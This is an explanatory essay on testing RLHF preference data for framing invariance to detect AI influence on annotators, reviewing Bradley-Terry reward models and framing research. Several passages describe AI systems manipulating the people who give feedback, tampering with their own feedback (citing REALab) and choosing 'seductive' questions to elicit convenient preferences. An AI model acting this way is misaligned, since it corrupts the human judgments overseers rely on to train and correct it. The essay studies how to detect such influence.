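# Framing invariance as a test for manipulated or constructed preference data

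## Preference data and the proposal to check it for invariance

A person's judgments show framing invariance when they stay the same under every equivalent description of the question and the options. More broadly, the term also covers judgments that stay the same when the order of the options or the identity of the person asking changes. Psychologists have long compared answers across framings to study whether people hold settled preferences. Framing invariance matters for AI because developers train language models on preference data, which are recorded judgments about which of several AI outputs is better, or how good one is. If an AI system has influenced the people who supply those judgments, later systems will learn that influence. One proposal for detecting it is to ask for the same judgment in several equivalent ways and check whether the answer changes.

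### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue a document, but it is also prone to reproducing whatever the text contained, including harmful material. Developers then adjust it towards answers that people want. A program can check some answers, such as sums or code that comes with tests. Nobody can write such a program for tact or clarity, so developers ask people to judge those. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this works mainly because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

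*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps. First, people called annotators rank a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several annotators have ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, perhaps by majority. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that scores outputs, and finally trains the language model further to make high-scoring outputs more likely. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they carry it out. Some also use AI judges, language models that make the comparisons in place of people, and Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown.

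Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I've had a headache most afternoons for two weeks. Should I see a doctor?" The model produces two answers. The cautious one declines to guess the cause, lists the symptoms that would call for urgent care, and recommends an appointment this week. The direct one says the most likely cause is tension or dehydration, suggests taking regular breaks and drinking more water, and recommends a doctor only if the headaches continue for another two weeks. An annotator named Ruth picks the cautious answer.

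Ruth's choice becomes a dataset entry containing the user's question, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. "Chosen" means only that she thought it the better of the two. Both answers might be wrong, or both might be fine. The entry may also omit much of what she thinks. Many developers collect comparisons on a graded scale, where she can say that one answer is much better or slightly better. A five-point scale usually has a tie in the middle. The eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models had no midpoint, so an annotator who saw no difference between the answers still had to favor one. Training then commonly reduces the grade to a single bit, A over B or B over A.

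### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(C) for the score of the cautious answer and r(D) for the score of the direct one. The probability that an annotator prefers the cautious answer is

P(C over D) = exp(r(C)) / (exp(r(C)) + exp(r(D))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(C) − r(D))))

If the cautious answer scores 1.5 and the direct one 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so annotators should choose the cautious answer about 73 times in 100. A gap of 2 would give 0.88, and a gap of zero would give 0.5. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the gap. Comparisons can therefore be used to estimate relative scores but never absolute ones, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its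 title with Lambert's book.

To fit the reward model, the developer works backwards from the annotators' choices, looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. Each comparison carries a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the annotator chose. The model gave the cautious answer a probability of 0.73, so Ruth's choice of it carries a penalty of 0.31. If she had picked the direct answer, the penalty would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores closer together. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, though Liu and colleagues show that it rests on the same formula.

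Once fitted, the reward model stands in for Ruth and her colleagues. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score minus a penalty for moving too far from the language model's earlier behaviour. Developers add the penalty because the reward model copies the annotators' judgements imperfectly, and a heavily optimised language model can exploit the imperfections. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, says the single score combines helpfulness, honesty and tone with the annotator's culture, the interface, and whatever the framing of the comparison nudged the annotator towards.

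The formula implies that Ruth has a single value for each answer and that her choice reflects the gap between the two values plus some randomness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three consequences. Her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Separate comparisons are independent, and it makes no difference which annotator judges them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper from the field of collective decision-making, describes the same idealisation more loosely, saying that people have well-defined, consistent preferences and report them with a little random noise.

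Researchers know that real annotators depart from this picture. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes preferences that run in a circle because a different quality decides each comparison. Ruth might prefer the cautious answer to the direct one for safety, the direct one to a third for clarity, and the third to the cautious one for warmth. A common repair for differences between annotators multiplies the score gap by a reliability number for each person. With a gap of 1, an annotator of reliability 2 chooses the cautious answer 88 per cent of the time, and one of reliability 0.5 chooses it 62 per cent of the time. The repair allows Ruth to be more or less consistent than her colleagues, but they are all still judging by the same underlying scores.

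Neither version has a term for how the developer worded the instruction to Ruth, which answer appeared first on her screen, or who seemed to want her opinion. The score depends only on the user's question and the answer, so under the Bradley-Terry model these things cannot change the probability of her choice. If they do change it in practice, the fitting procedure can only account for the difference by changing the scores.

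A figure such as 73 per cent could also come from two different groups of annotators. In one, 73 per cent of the annotators always choose the cautious answer and the rest always choose the direct one. In the other, every annotator wavers and chooses the cautious answer 73 per cent of the time. One judgment from each person can't distinguish the two groups, but a second can. The settled annotators all repeat their answers, while about 39 per cent of the waverers switch (2 × 0.73 × 0.27, if the two answers are independent). Public datasets seldom allow this comparison because, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not capture genuine preferences, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Even agreement between different annotators often goes unreported. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing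 of AI for mental health, cites a review that found no such statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers. Anyone who wants to check for invariance will usually have to ask the annotators again.

### The four checks

In each check, Ruth judges the headache comparison a second time. The flip rate is the share of judgments, over many comparisons, that change between two versions.

The *reworded question* check changes the instruction from "Which answer is better?" to something like "Which of these two answers is the better one?" *Utility Engineering* (2025) did something similar with AI models, replacing "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?" The check can also reword the material being judged. Ghafouri and colleagues compared one annotator's harm ratings for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. The check is valid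 only if the two versions are equivalent, and small edits can change the meaning. Among Coyne's sample instructions, "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" allows annotators to give their own verdict, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" requires them to guess what other people think.

The *swapped order* check keeps the wording the same but shows the direct answer first. If Ruth chose the cautious answer when it came first and now chooses the direct one, she has picked the first answer both times and changed her judgment.

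For the *different asker* check, the question and answers stay the same, but the request appears to come from someone else: a hospital, the company that built the chatbot, or the chatbot itself. Ghafouri and colleagues do not include this check. They test wording, order, repetition, and whether an annotator takes consistent positions across different items that involve the same value. The asker matters when the concern is AI influence, because an AI may be asking the question. *The overfitting utility problem for value learning AIs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI that can ask a person either a "seductive" question or a dull one, and gets a different apparent preference depending on which it asks. An AI that assumes the person is rational can still fit both answers by treating the person as having different preferences in a world where the seductive question is asked. It could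 then ask whichever question makes its task easier.

In the *identical retest*, Ruth judges the same comparisons again after an interval, with the same instruction, order and asker. Her flip rate is the retest noise, which is the baseline for the other checks. Suppose Ruth judges 200 comparisons, then changes 24 of her judgements on an identical retest and 40 when the wording is different. Her flip rates are 12 and 20 per cent, so the excess flip rate for wording is 8 percentage points.

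### The argument for using the checks to detect influence

Ghafouri and colleagues designed their checks to find responses with a weak preference behind them, or none. Using checks of this sort to find out whether an AI has influenced the annotators takes a further argument. Nobody seems to have published it whole, but it can be put together from claims that researchers do make and worries they do voice:

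1. A genuine preference survives equivalent changes of wording, order and asker.
2. AI influence makes judgments depend on such changes.
3. Testers can tell that dependence from the ordinary instability of people's judgments.
4. So failing the check indicates AI influence, and passing it indicates that there was none.

The claim about genuine preferences is close to what Ghafouri and colleagues call their core principle, that "genuine preferences should manifest consistently across theoretically equivalent measurement conditions". Suppose Ruth prefers the cautious answer because she thinks a doctor should look at any headache that keeps coming back for two weeks. Her reason is just as good when the cautious answer appears second, or when a hospital is asking instead of a software company. If she has that reason and is acting on it, her choice should stay the same.

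The claim about AI influence has less direct precedent. *REALab* (2020), a paper on AI systems that tamper with their own feedback, connected the psychology of framing to training. It cited a long record of experiments in which stated preferences are easy to sway, and singled out how much algorithms can sway them. The premise further assumes that this influence works through cues. Suppose Ruth has spent a month with an assistant that gives short, confident advice and always calls it "useful". She now picks the direct answer when asked which is more useful, but goes back to the cautious one when asked which is more helpful. She might also choose the direct answer when the assistant appears to be asking and the cautious one when a hospital does. An AI could instead have changed her mind openly, with good reasons. An account of manipulation has to separate that from covert or misleading influence,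 but the premise as stated covers both.

Ruth would change some of her choices even if she had never used the assistant, because she gets tired or finds the two answers almost equally good. To distinguish this ordinary instability from the assistant's influence, testers need a difference they can measure. They could look for an excess flip rate, and for a larger excess among annotators who had used the assistant than among those who had not.

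The two verdicts in the conclusion rest on different premises. If Ruth's judgments fail the check, the argument is that genuine preferences would have survived the change and the testers have ruled out ordinary instability, so influence is the remaining explanation. If her judgments pass, the argument is that influence would have made them depend on wording, order or who asks, and they do not. The verdict on a pass requires the premise about AI influence to hold for every form the influence might take, because the check would miss any form that leaves judgments steady. A developer needs this verdict to certify a dataset as free of AI influence, but can use the verdict on failure alone to pick out suspicious data for a closer look.

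## When two versions of a question are equivalent

When Ruth changes her choice after a tester rewords the instruction, the change is evidence of a problem only if both versions should have got the same answer. Otherwise, she may have answered two different questions. Psychologists and economists have argued for more than forty years about when two versions are equivalent, often over a single example.

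### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme with a guaranteed result and a gamble. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another of 155 read them described as deaths.

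| Description | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so the two certain options have the same outcome, and so do the two gambles. Each student saw only one version, so nobody switched. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the students (72 minus 22 per cent) would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people tend to avoid risk when thinking about gains and accept it when thinking about losses.

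The effect can be much smaller when the same people answer both versions. In their own experiment, reported in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) found that 71 per cent chose the certain option when the outcomes were framed as lives saved and 55 per cent when they were framed as deaths. About 20 per cent of participants switched in the direction of the framing effect, and some of that switching may be retest noise. These figures cover only the 53 per cent of participants who passed a comprehension question.

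The rule these students broke is framing invariance in its narrow sense, which decision researchers call description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. The economist Kenneth Arrow used the logicians' word, extensionality. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981), he says a choice should depend on the set of things available and not on how someone describes it. If all prices and a shopper's income double, for example, the shopper can still afford exactly the same baskets of goods and should buy the same one. In Arrow's example of a violation, 84 per cent of physicians given survival rates for two cancer treatments preferred surgery to radiation, compared with 50 per cent of another group given the same figures as death rates.

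Some researchers doubt that the two disease problems are equivalent, and McKenzie and colleagues review several of their objections. Kühberger pointed out that "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and found that the effect disappeared when the certain option gave both numbers. Mandel argued that people read the sentence as "at least 200 people will be saved", which makes the certain option better than the gamble, since the gamble saves 200 on average. Reading the other version as "at least 400 people will die" makes the certain option worse than the gamble, so someone who picks the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second is choosing correctly both times. McKenzie and colleagues are not persuaded that this reading explains much, because similar effects occur with sums of money, which people are unlikely to read as minimums. Still, researchers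 disagree about whether even these two short problems are equivalent, so a tester who rewrites a few hundred chatbot comparisons should expect some of the pairs not to be.

### Choice with frames

In the standard theory, a person's choice depends only on the set of options, A. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add a frame, f, and write the choice as c(A, f). A frame is something the person can observe that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and an online shop's default option.

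For the headache comparison, A contains the cautious answer and the direct answer, and f might be their order on the screen. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one if none is. If Ruth chooses this way, she picks the first answer when she finds both good enough and the second when she finds neither good enough, so swapping the order changes her choice in both cases. She chooses the same answer in both orders only when she finds exactly one good enough.

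A developer who records Ruth's choices but not the order sees only that she sometimes picks the cautious answer and sometimes the direct one. Salant and Rubinstein show that any such record could have come from someone who was responding to frames. So a preference dataset needs to store the frame with each choice if anyone is to check it later. Salant and Rubinstein also rank one option above another if the person picks it under every frame. This is close to the premise that a genuine preference stays the same across equivalent versions of a question.

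The notation doesn't determine what belongs in A and what belongs in f, and Salant and Rubinstein warn that this is easy to get wrong. They imagine a matchmaker choosing a man for a particular woman. The matchmaker may well choose a different man for a different woman, but it would be a mistake to treat the woman as a frame, because matching the same man with someone else is a different outcome.

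### Information in the choice of words

A cup is half full exactly when it is half empty, but a listener may have reason to draw different conclusions from the two descriptions. The listener usually learns both how full the cup is and how the speaker chose to describe it, and that choice may be informative.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore propose a stricter standard, information equivalence. Two descriptions meet it when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's decision to use one of them. In symbols, suppose that C is some background fact and that speakers are more likely to use description "A" when C is true:

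P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

If the only alternative is "B", Bayes' rule gives

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

A rational listener should therefore think C more likely after hearing "A" than after hearing "B".

Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, while others had five black and one white. When the rolls came out three black and three white, 83 per cent of people with the mostly white die reported how many times black came up, compared with 36 per cent of those with the mostly black die. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected. A listener who starts at even odds on which die was rolled should therefore raise the probability of the mostly white die to 70 per cent (0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36)) on hearing "black three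 times out of six", and lower it to 21 per cent on hearing "white three times out of six".

Listeners do pick up on this. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put a half-full or a half-empty cup on the table. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. Speakers can also hint at approval through their choice of words. Participants who had to report a research team's record to a manager saw the same record whether they had read that the team was excellent or terrible. They were more likely to give the number of successes if they had read that it was excellent, and the number of failures if terrible.

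It is less clear whether this explains the disease problem, and Sher and McKenzie leave the question open. They asked people which programme they preferred and then had them describe the options to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. This hints that people's wording reflects their preference, but most people described the gamble using both lives saved and deaths, which neither of the original versions does.

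If a developer asks Ruth, "How safe is the direct answer?" and later, "How risky is the direct answer?", she might reasonably suspect from the second question that somebody has noticed a risk, and rate the answer lower. The order of the two things in a comparison can also matter. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 597 people read a report saying either that girls do as well as boys at maths or that boys do as well as girls. Readers tend to take the group mentioned second as the standard. Among participants who did not name these statements as an influence on their judgment, 77 per cent of those who read the first version said that boys were naturally better, compared with 35 per cent of those who read the second. The gap was smaller among participants who did name them, at 51 and 29 per cent.

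Holmes and colleagues also measured how well each person could work out a writer's beliefs from this kind of sentence. People who were better at it were more likely to favour the group mentioned second. This is a problem for a test of preference data because, if the two versions carry different hints, the test may flag the most attentive readers.

### Who is asking, and for whom

Ruth can often infer how her judgment will be used from who asks for it. If a hospital asks, she may assume that the answer will go to its patients, some of them seriously ill. If the company that built the chatbot asks, she may picture a much larger and healthier group. She could choose the cautious answer for the hospital and the direct one for the company without changing her view of what each group needs. The asker would then have changed the outcome Ruth was choosing, as the woman did in the matchmaking example.

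The asker also affects how much weight a hint deserves. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 people and consistently found a smaller framing effect when the speaker and listener were competing than when they were cooperating, which makes sense if people trust a competitor's hints less. The experiments varied the relationship between the two people, so they provide only indirect evidence about changing just the asker's name. But Ruth may have a similar reason to answer differently if she believes a chatbot is seeking approval of its own answer.

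Changing who the user's message is about raises a related difficulty. "I've had a headache most afternoons for two weeks" could become "My flatmate has had a headache most afternoons for two weeks." The symptoms are the same, but the user can't feel them, may not know about other symptoms, and can't make the flatmate go to a doctor. The cautious answer's list of urgent symptoms might now be more useful, because the user needs to know what to ask about. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports almost no difference between professionals' risk preferences when deciding for themselves and for others. A change of person may therefore often make little difference in practice, but the tester still can't assume that it should make none.

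### Negation and text embeddings

Paraphrasing a question should not change the answer, but negating it should reverse the answer. An annotator who answers yes to "Is the direct answer safe enough to send?" should answer no to "Is the direct answer too unsafe to send?" A program that only counts changed answers would record this annotator as inconsistent and someone who says yes to everything as consistent. Testers can use negated questions, but they have to reverse the expected answer and should check that people understood the question.

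Testers with thousands of items to pair may use software to decide which texts mean the same thing. The usual tool is a text embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text's meaning. Software compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction and equals 1 when the directions match exactly. Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to match the prompts in their comparison of harm ratings.

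Cosine similarity often reflects wording and topic more than meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that used it to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The program passed any rewrite that scored above 0.60. One rewrite that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness scored 0.96. The program missed all 56 changes in meaning that Frias tried. A stricter cut-off would not have helped much, because the altered instructions scored between 0.83 and 0.9997 and the faithful rewrites between 0.87 and 0.99.

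This is because reversing a sentence's meaning may take one new word, while a paraphrase that keeps the meaning can replace nearly all of them. In Frias's examples, a reversed sentence typically shared about 72 per cent of its words with the original, and a complete rewording only about 6 per cent. The program did even worse with changed quantities and with "must" weakened to "should" than with negation, and a tester might make such edits by accident.

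*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar example from a different embedding model. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96, but negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the standard definition of similarity, which is based mainly on topic and doesn't account for negation.

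Embeddings do contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine setups ranked the paraphrase as closer in 79 to 90 per cent of comparisons, though each condition had only ten pairs. A tester could reasonably use embeddings to find candidate pairs in a large dataset, but would need another method to decide whether the pairs are equivalent.

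### Better checks

One better criterion is mutual entailment. Two statements entail each other if anyone who accepts either one must accept the other. Questions are neither true nor false, so the tester first turns each question into the statement an annotator makes by answering it. For example, "The cautious answer is better" and "Of these two answers, the cautious one is the better" entail each other. "The cautious answer is safer" is not equivalent to either, because an answer can be safer but worse overall. The criterion also rules out rewordings that negate the statement or change a quantity.

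Software can also try to judge whether two versions are equivalent, but it needs testing on examples that someone else wrote. Frias tried a model trained to judge entailment, and it scored 0.83 on one set of examples but 0.53 on a separately written set, where 0.5 is chance. For a few hundred items, having people read them is probably safer.

Checking for entailment can't detect hints, since "half full" and "half empty" entail each other but hint at different things. To detect hints, the tester needs independent raters who are not annotators in the study and have not interacted with the AI whose influence is being tested. These raters can repeat both parts of Sher and McKenzie's work. In the first, the tester tells some raters that the cautious answer is much better and others that the direct answer is, then asks them all which of two instructions they would give an annotator. If the two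 groups pick different instructions, the wording carries a hint. In the second, other raters see only one instruction and guess which answer the asker favours. If their guesses depend on the wording, annotators could be picking up the same hint.

The tester can also show both versions side by side and ask whether the difference matters. Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 definition covers descriptions that the decision maker would, on reflection, see as the same problem. Kahneman later wrote that the decision maker should be the judge of this, after considering both versions. He and Tversky believed that people who saw that their answers conflicted wished to be consistent, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that they offered only anecdotes. Frisch reported in 1993 that, of the people who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem, 69 per cent in one experiment and 47 per cent in another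 said that the two versions should be treated the same.

McKenzie and colleagues found something similar with minced beef described as "85% lean" or "15% fat". People rated how lean it was compared with other beef on the market, and 45 per cent gave different ratings to the two descriptions. When they saw the descriptions together and could revise their ratings, only 15 per cent of participants did. Those who had given different ratings at first also thought it more reasonable to do so (6.4 on an 11-point scale) than the rest did (3.3). They may have noticed a real hint in the wording about how the beef compared with other beef, but they may also have been defending their earlier ratings.

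Letting the annotator alone decide whether two versions are equivalent creates a further problem in a test of AI influence. If an assistant has taught Ruth that "useful" means quick and confident while "helpful" means kind, she may sincerely say that the two questions differ. If the tester accepted her verdict, the test would miss the change it is meant to detect. So the independent raters should decide which versions are equivalent before Ruth judges anything. It is still worth asking her afterwards to compare the versions side by side, because she may point out a difference that everyone else missed.

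### What may vary in the headache comparison

Changing "Which answer is better?" to "Which of these two answers is the better one?" is very unlikely to change the question's meaning. Swapping "useful" for "helpful" is riskier, because many people who have never used the assistant might call the direct answer more useful and the cautious one more helpful. The tester should make that swap only if the independent raters treat the words as interchangeable.

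The order of the answers shouldn't matter, as long as Ruth knows the computer shuffles it. Otherwise she might guess that the developer puts the newer model's answer first. Telling her about the shuffling may not stop the order from affecting her choice. When Ghasemi and colleagues made it clear that a speaker had little freedom to choose the wording, the framing effect shrank only some of the time. But once Ruth knows the order is random, she has no good reason to let it influence her.

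When the tester varies who is asking, each version should state whatever Ruth might infer from the asker's name, so that it stays the same. Each version could say that her choices will train a chatbot for the general public and that she should pick the answer that would be better for the person who wrote the message. Comparing two hospitals is then cleaner than comparing a hospital with a software company. Comparing the company with the chatbot itself is closer to the worry about AI influence, but Ruth may have reason to trust them differently, so a change in her judgment is weaker evidence of a manipulated or constructed preference.

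The user's message should be reworded the least. "Two weeks" can become "14 days", but changing "most afternoons" to "some afternoons" would make the headaches less frequent. Even changing "Should I see a doctor?" to "Do I need to see a doctor?" is risky, because a visit can be sensible without being necessary.

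## Why sincere judgments change with the question

A genuine preference can change with the wording, order or asker of a question, even when the versions are equivalent. Psychologists have been finding for more than fifty years that people often fail these checks even when nobody is trying to influence them. Slovic (1995) reviews this work in *The Construction of Preference* and concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, so the question helps determine the answer. The disease problem is one example, but Slovic's main evidence comes from changing the method of asking.

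Slovic quotes Tversky and Thaler on three views of what people do when they report a value. The value might already exist, like body temperature, and people report it with some error. They might know it directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or they might have no value to report until someone asks, and construct one then. The Bradley-Terry model fits the first view, since it assumes that Ruth has a true value for each chatbot answer and that her judgments reflect it with some error. Slovic thinks the evidence favours construction, at least for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and gambles.

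### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair contained a safe bet and a long shot, such as these:

- Safe bet: a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

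On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot pays $3.94. The students said which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw each bet separately and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Their answers over six pairs of bets divided as follows.

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% (a) | 42.5% (b) |
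| Chose the long shot | 3.1% (c) | 45.9% (d) |

Someone with a single value for each bet should put the higher price on the one they chose. The students failed to do this 45.6 per cent of the time. In nearly all of those cases, they chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

Careless answers would also produce some mismatches, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what carelessness could explain. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and makes random slips at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The two error rates cancel out, leaving

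p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The shares in the table give about 0.29. Random slips alone can't have produced these answers, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. On a scale from 1 to 4, those who chose the safe bet rated the strength of their preference about the same when they went on to reverse it (3.10) as when they stayed consistent (3.06).

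Real money didn't remove the effect. In another of the experiments, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8, after making every choice and setting every price three times. In their final answers, they chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher 32 per cent of the time, and did the opposite 5 per cent of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then found reversals among the customers of a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets there, Slovic reports that 87 per cent of the players who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

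These people violated procedure invariance, the rule that every method of asking should give the same ranking. To look for the cause, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later had people also choose between each bet and a sum of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If they then take $5 over the long shot, their $6 price was too high by the standard of their own choices. According to Slovic, overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals, while only 10 per cent came from circular choices. He adds that the term "overpricing" doesn't imply that the choices showed people's true preferences and the prices were mistaken.

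### Why the method changes the ranking

One explanation is that people give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as their answer. Someone setting a price in dollars, unlike someone choosing between two bets, tends to start from the dollars they could win and adjust downwards for the odds, usually by too little. The long shot has the bigger prize, so it ends up with the higher price.

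This account predicts fewer reversals when the prizes aren't money. Slovic and two colleagues replaced the cash with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, and the reversal rate fell from 41 to 24 per cent. The account also predicts reversals without gambles, as long as one attribute is an amount of money. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent took the earlier payment. When they were asked what immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75 per cent gave a higher amount for the later one.

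A second influence, according to *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988), is that people give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when working out a trade-off. In one problem, a highway safety programme saved more lives than its rival but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67 per cent of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Others saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. If the missing figure was the $55 million cost of the programme that saved more lives, for example, an answer below $55 million implied a preference for the other programme. Only 4 per cent of answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

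The option that is best on the most important attribute is easy to choose and easy to justify. In another experiment Slovic describes, 41 per cent of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had predicted this because they thought that people need reasons for a choice and that the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler.

Annotators may judge the same answers differently when they choose between them than when they score each one separately. If Ruth thinks safety is the most important quality in medical advice, she may choose a cautious answer over a direct one, but still give the direct one a higher score for its clarity and brevity when she rates them separately. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found that the most important attribute had more influence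 on choices than on pricing or matching tasks, with ratings in between. So a developer who switches from comparisons to ratings could get a different ranking of the answers even if the annotators' views haven't changed.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) favour another explanation, that people's values for money and risk stay fixed while the method of asking changes the rule for combining them. If they are right, people's answers rest on stable values, but a developer who records only the answers has no obvious way to tell which method reveals those values.

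### Guesses and mixed feelings

Some people have no view at all and answer anyway. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that this was common in opinion surveys, using interviews that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 would have done so by chance. Their 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better.

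Converse proposed that some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else was guessing. He tested this on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, where the correlation between the 1956 and 1958 answers was only 0.24. If he was right, anyone who switched sides between those years was guessing, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should be uncorrelated. Those who didn't switch would be a mixture of people with opinions and guessers who repeated their answer by chance, and he calculated that their correlation should be 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 for those who switched and 0.49 for those who didn't.

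No other question fitted Converse's account as well, and he allowed that a few people were really changing their minds. He also found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers about it. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) contrasts his account with that of Christopher Achen, who thought that most people had stable attitudes and that vague questions made them look unstable.

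Zaller and Feldman suspected that many people hold more than one opinion on an issue. They arranged telephone interviews with 457 people in May 1987 and reinterviewed 360 of them in June, asking about government services, living standards and aid to Black Americans. They also asked what came to mind as people considered each question. About 40 per cent gave reasons on both sides of an issue in a single interview, and about two-thirds did so over the two interviews. People with reasons on both sides can sincerely give opposite answers a month apart.

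Zaller later developed the idea into a sampling model, in which people answer by averaging the considerations that happen to come to mind. He and Feldman thought a single consideration usually decided each answer in the 1987 data, though they didn't regard the evidence as conclusive.

Suppose Ruth has ten considerations about the headache answers, seven favouring the cautious one and three favouring the direct one. Under the model, if one comes to mind at random, she picks the cautious answer 70 per cent of the time, and on an identical retest she switches 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If three come to mind and she goes with the majority, she picks the cautious answer 82 per cent of the time and switches 30 per cent of the time. If she weighs all ten, she never switches.

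Now suppose three considerations come to mind each time she answers. Suppose also that a new wording, approved as equivalent by independent raters, makes four of her reasons for the cautious answer harder to recall. She then draws from three reasons on each side and picks each answer half the time. Her answers to the old and new wordings differ 50 per cent of the time, so her excess flip rate is 20 percentage points. No AI has influenced her, and her ten considerations have stayed the same.

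Someone who answers by tossing a coin switches answers half the time whether or not the wording changes, so their excess flip rate is zero. Subtracting retest noise therefore removes guessing from the measurement, but it leaves in the effects of wording on people with mixed feelings.

Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, suggest why equivalent questions might bring different considerations to mind. Someone picking one of three CDs first tries to remember what they like about each, while someone rejecting one starts with what they dislike. Whatever comes to mind first then makes the rest harder to recall. Ruth could therefore think of different things about the same answers when asked "Which answer would you send?" than when asked "Which answer would you hold back?", even if the tester correctly reverses the expected answer.

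Asking a question can also change what people later do. Weber and Johnson cite research in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised their purchases by about a third over the following months. An identical retest may therefore measure a preference that the original question helped to form.

### The order of questions

Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a poll from December 2008 in which 78 per cent of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. When the same question immediately followed one about President George W. Bush's performance, 88 per cent said they were dissatisfied.

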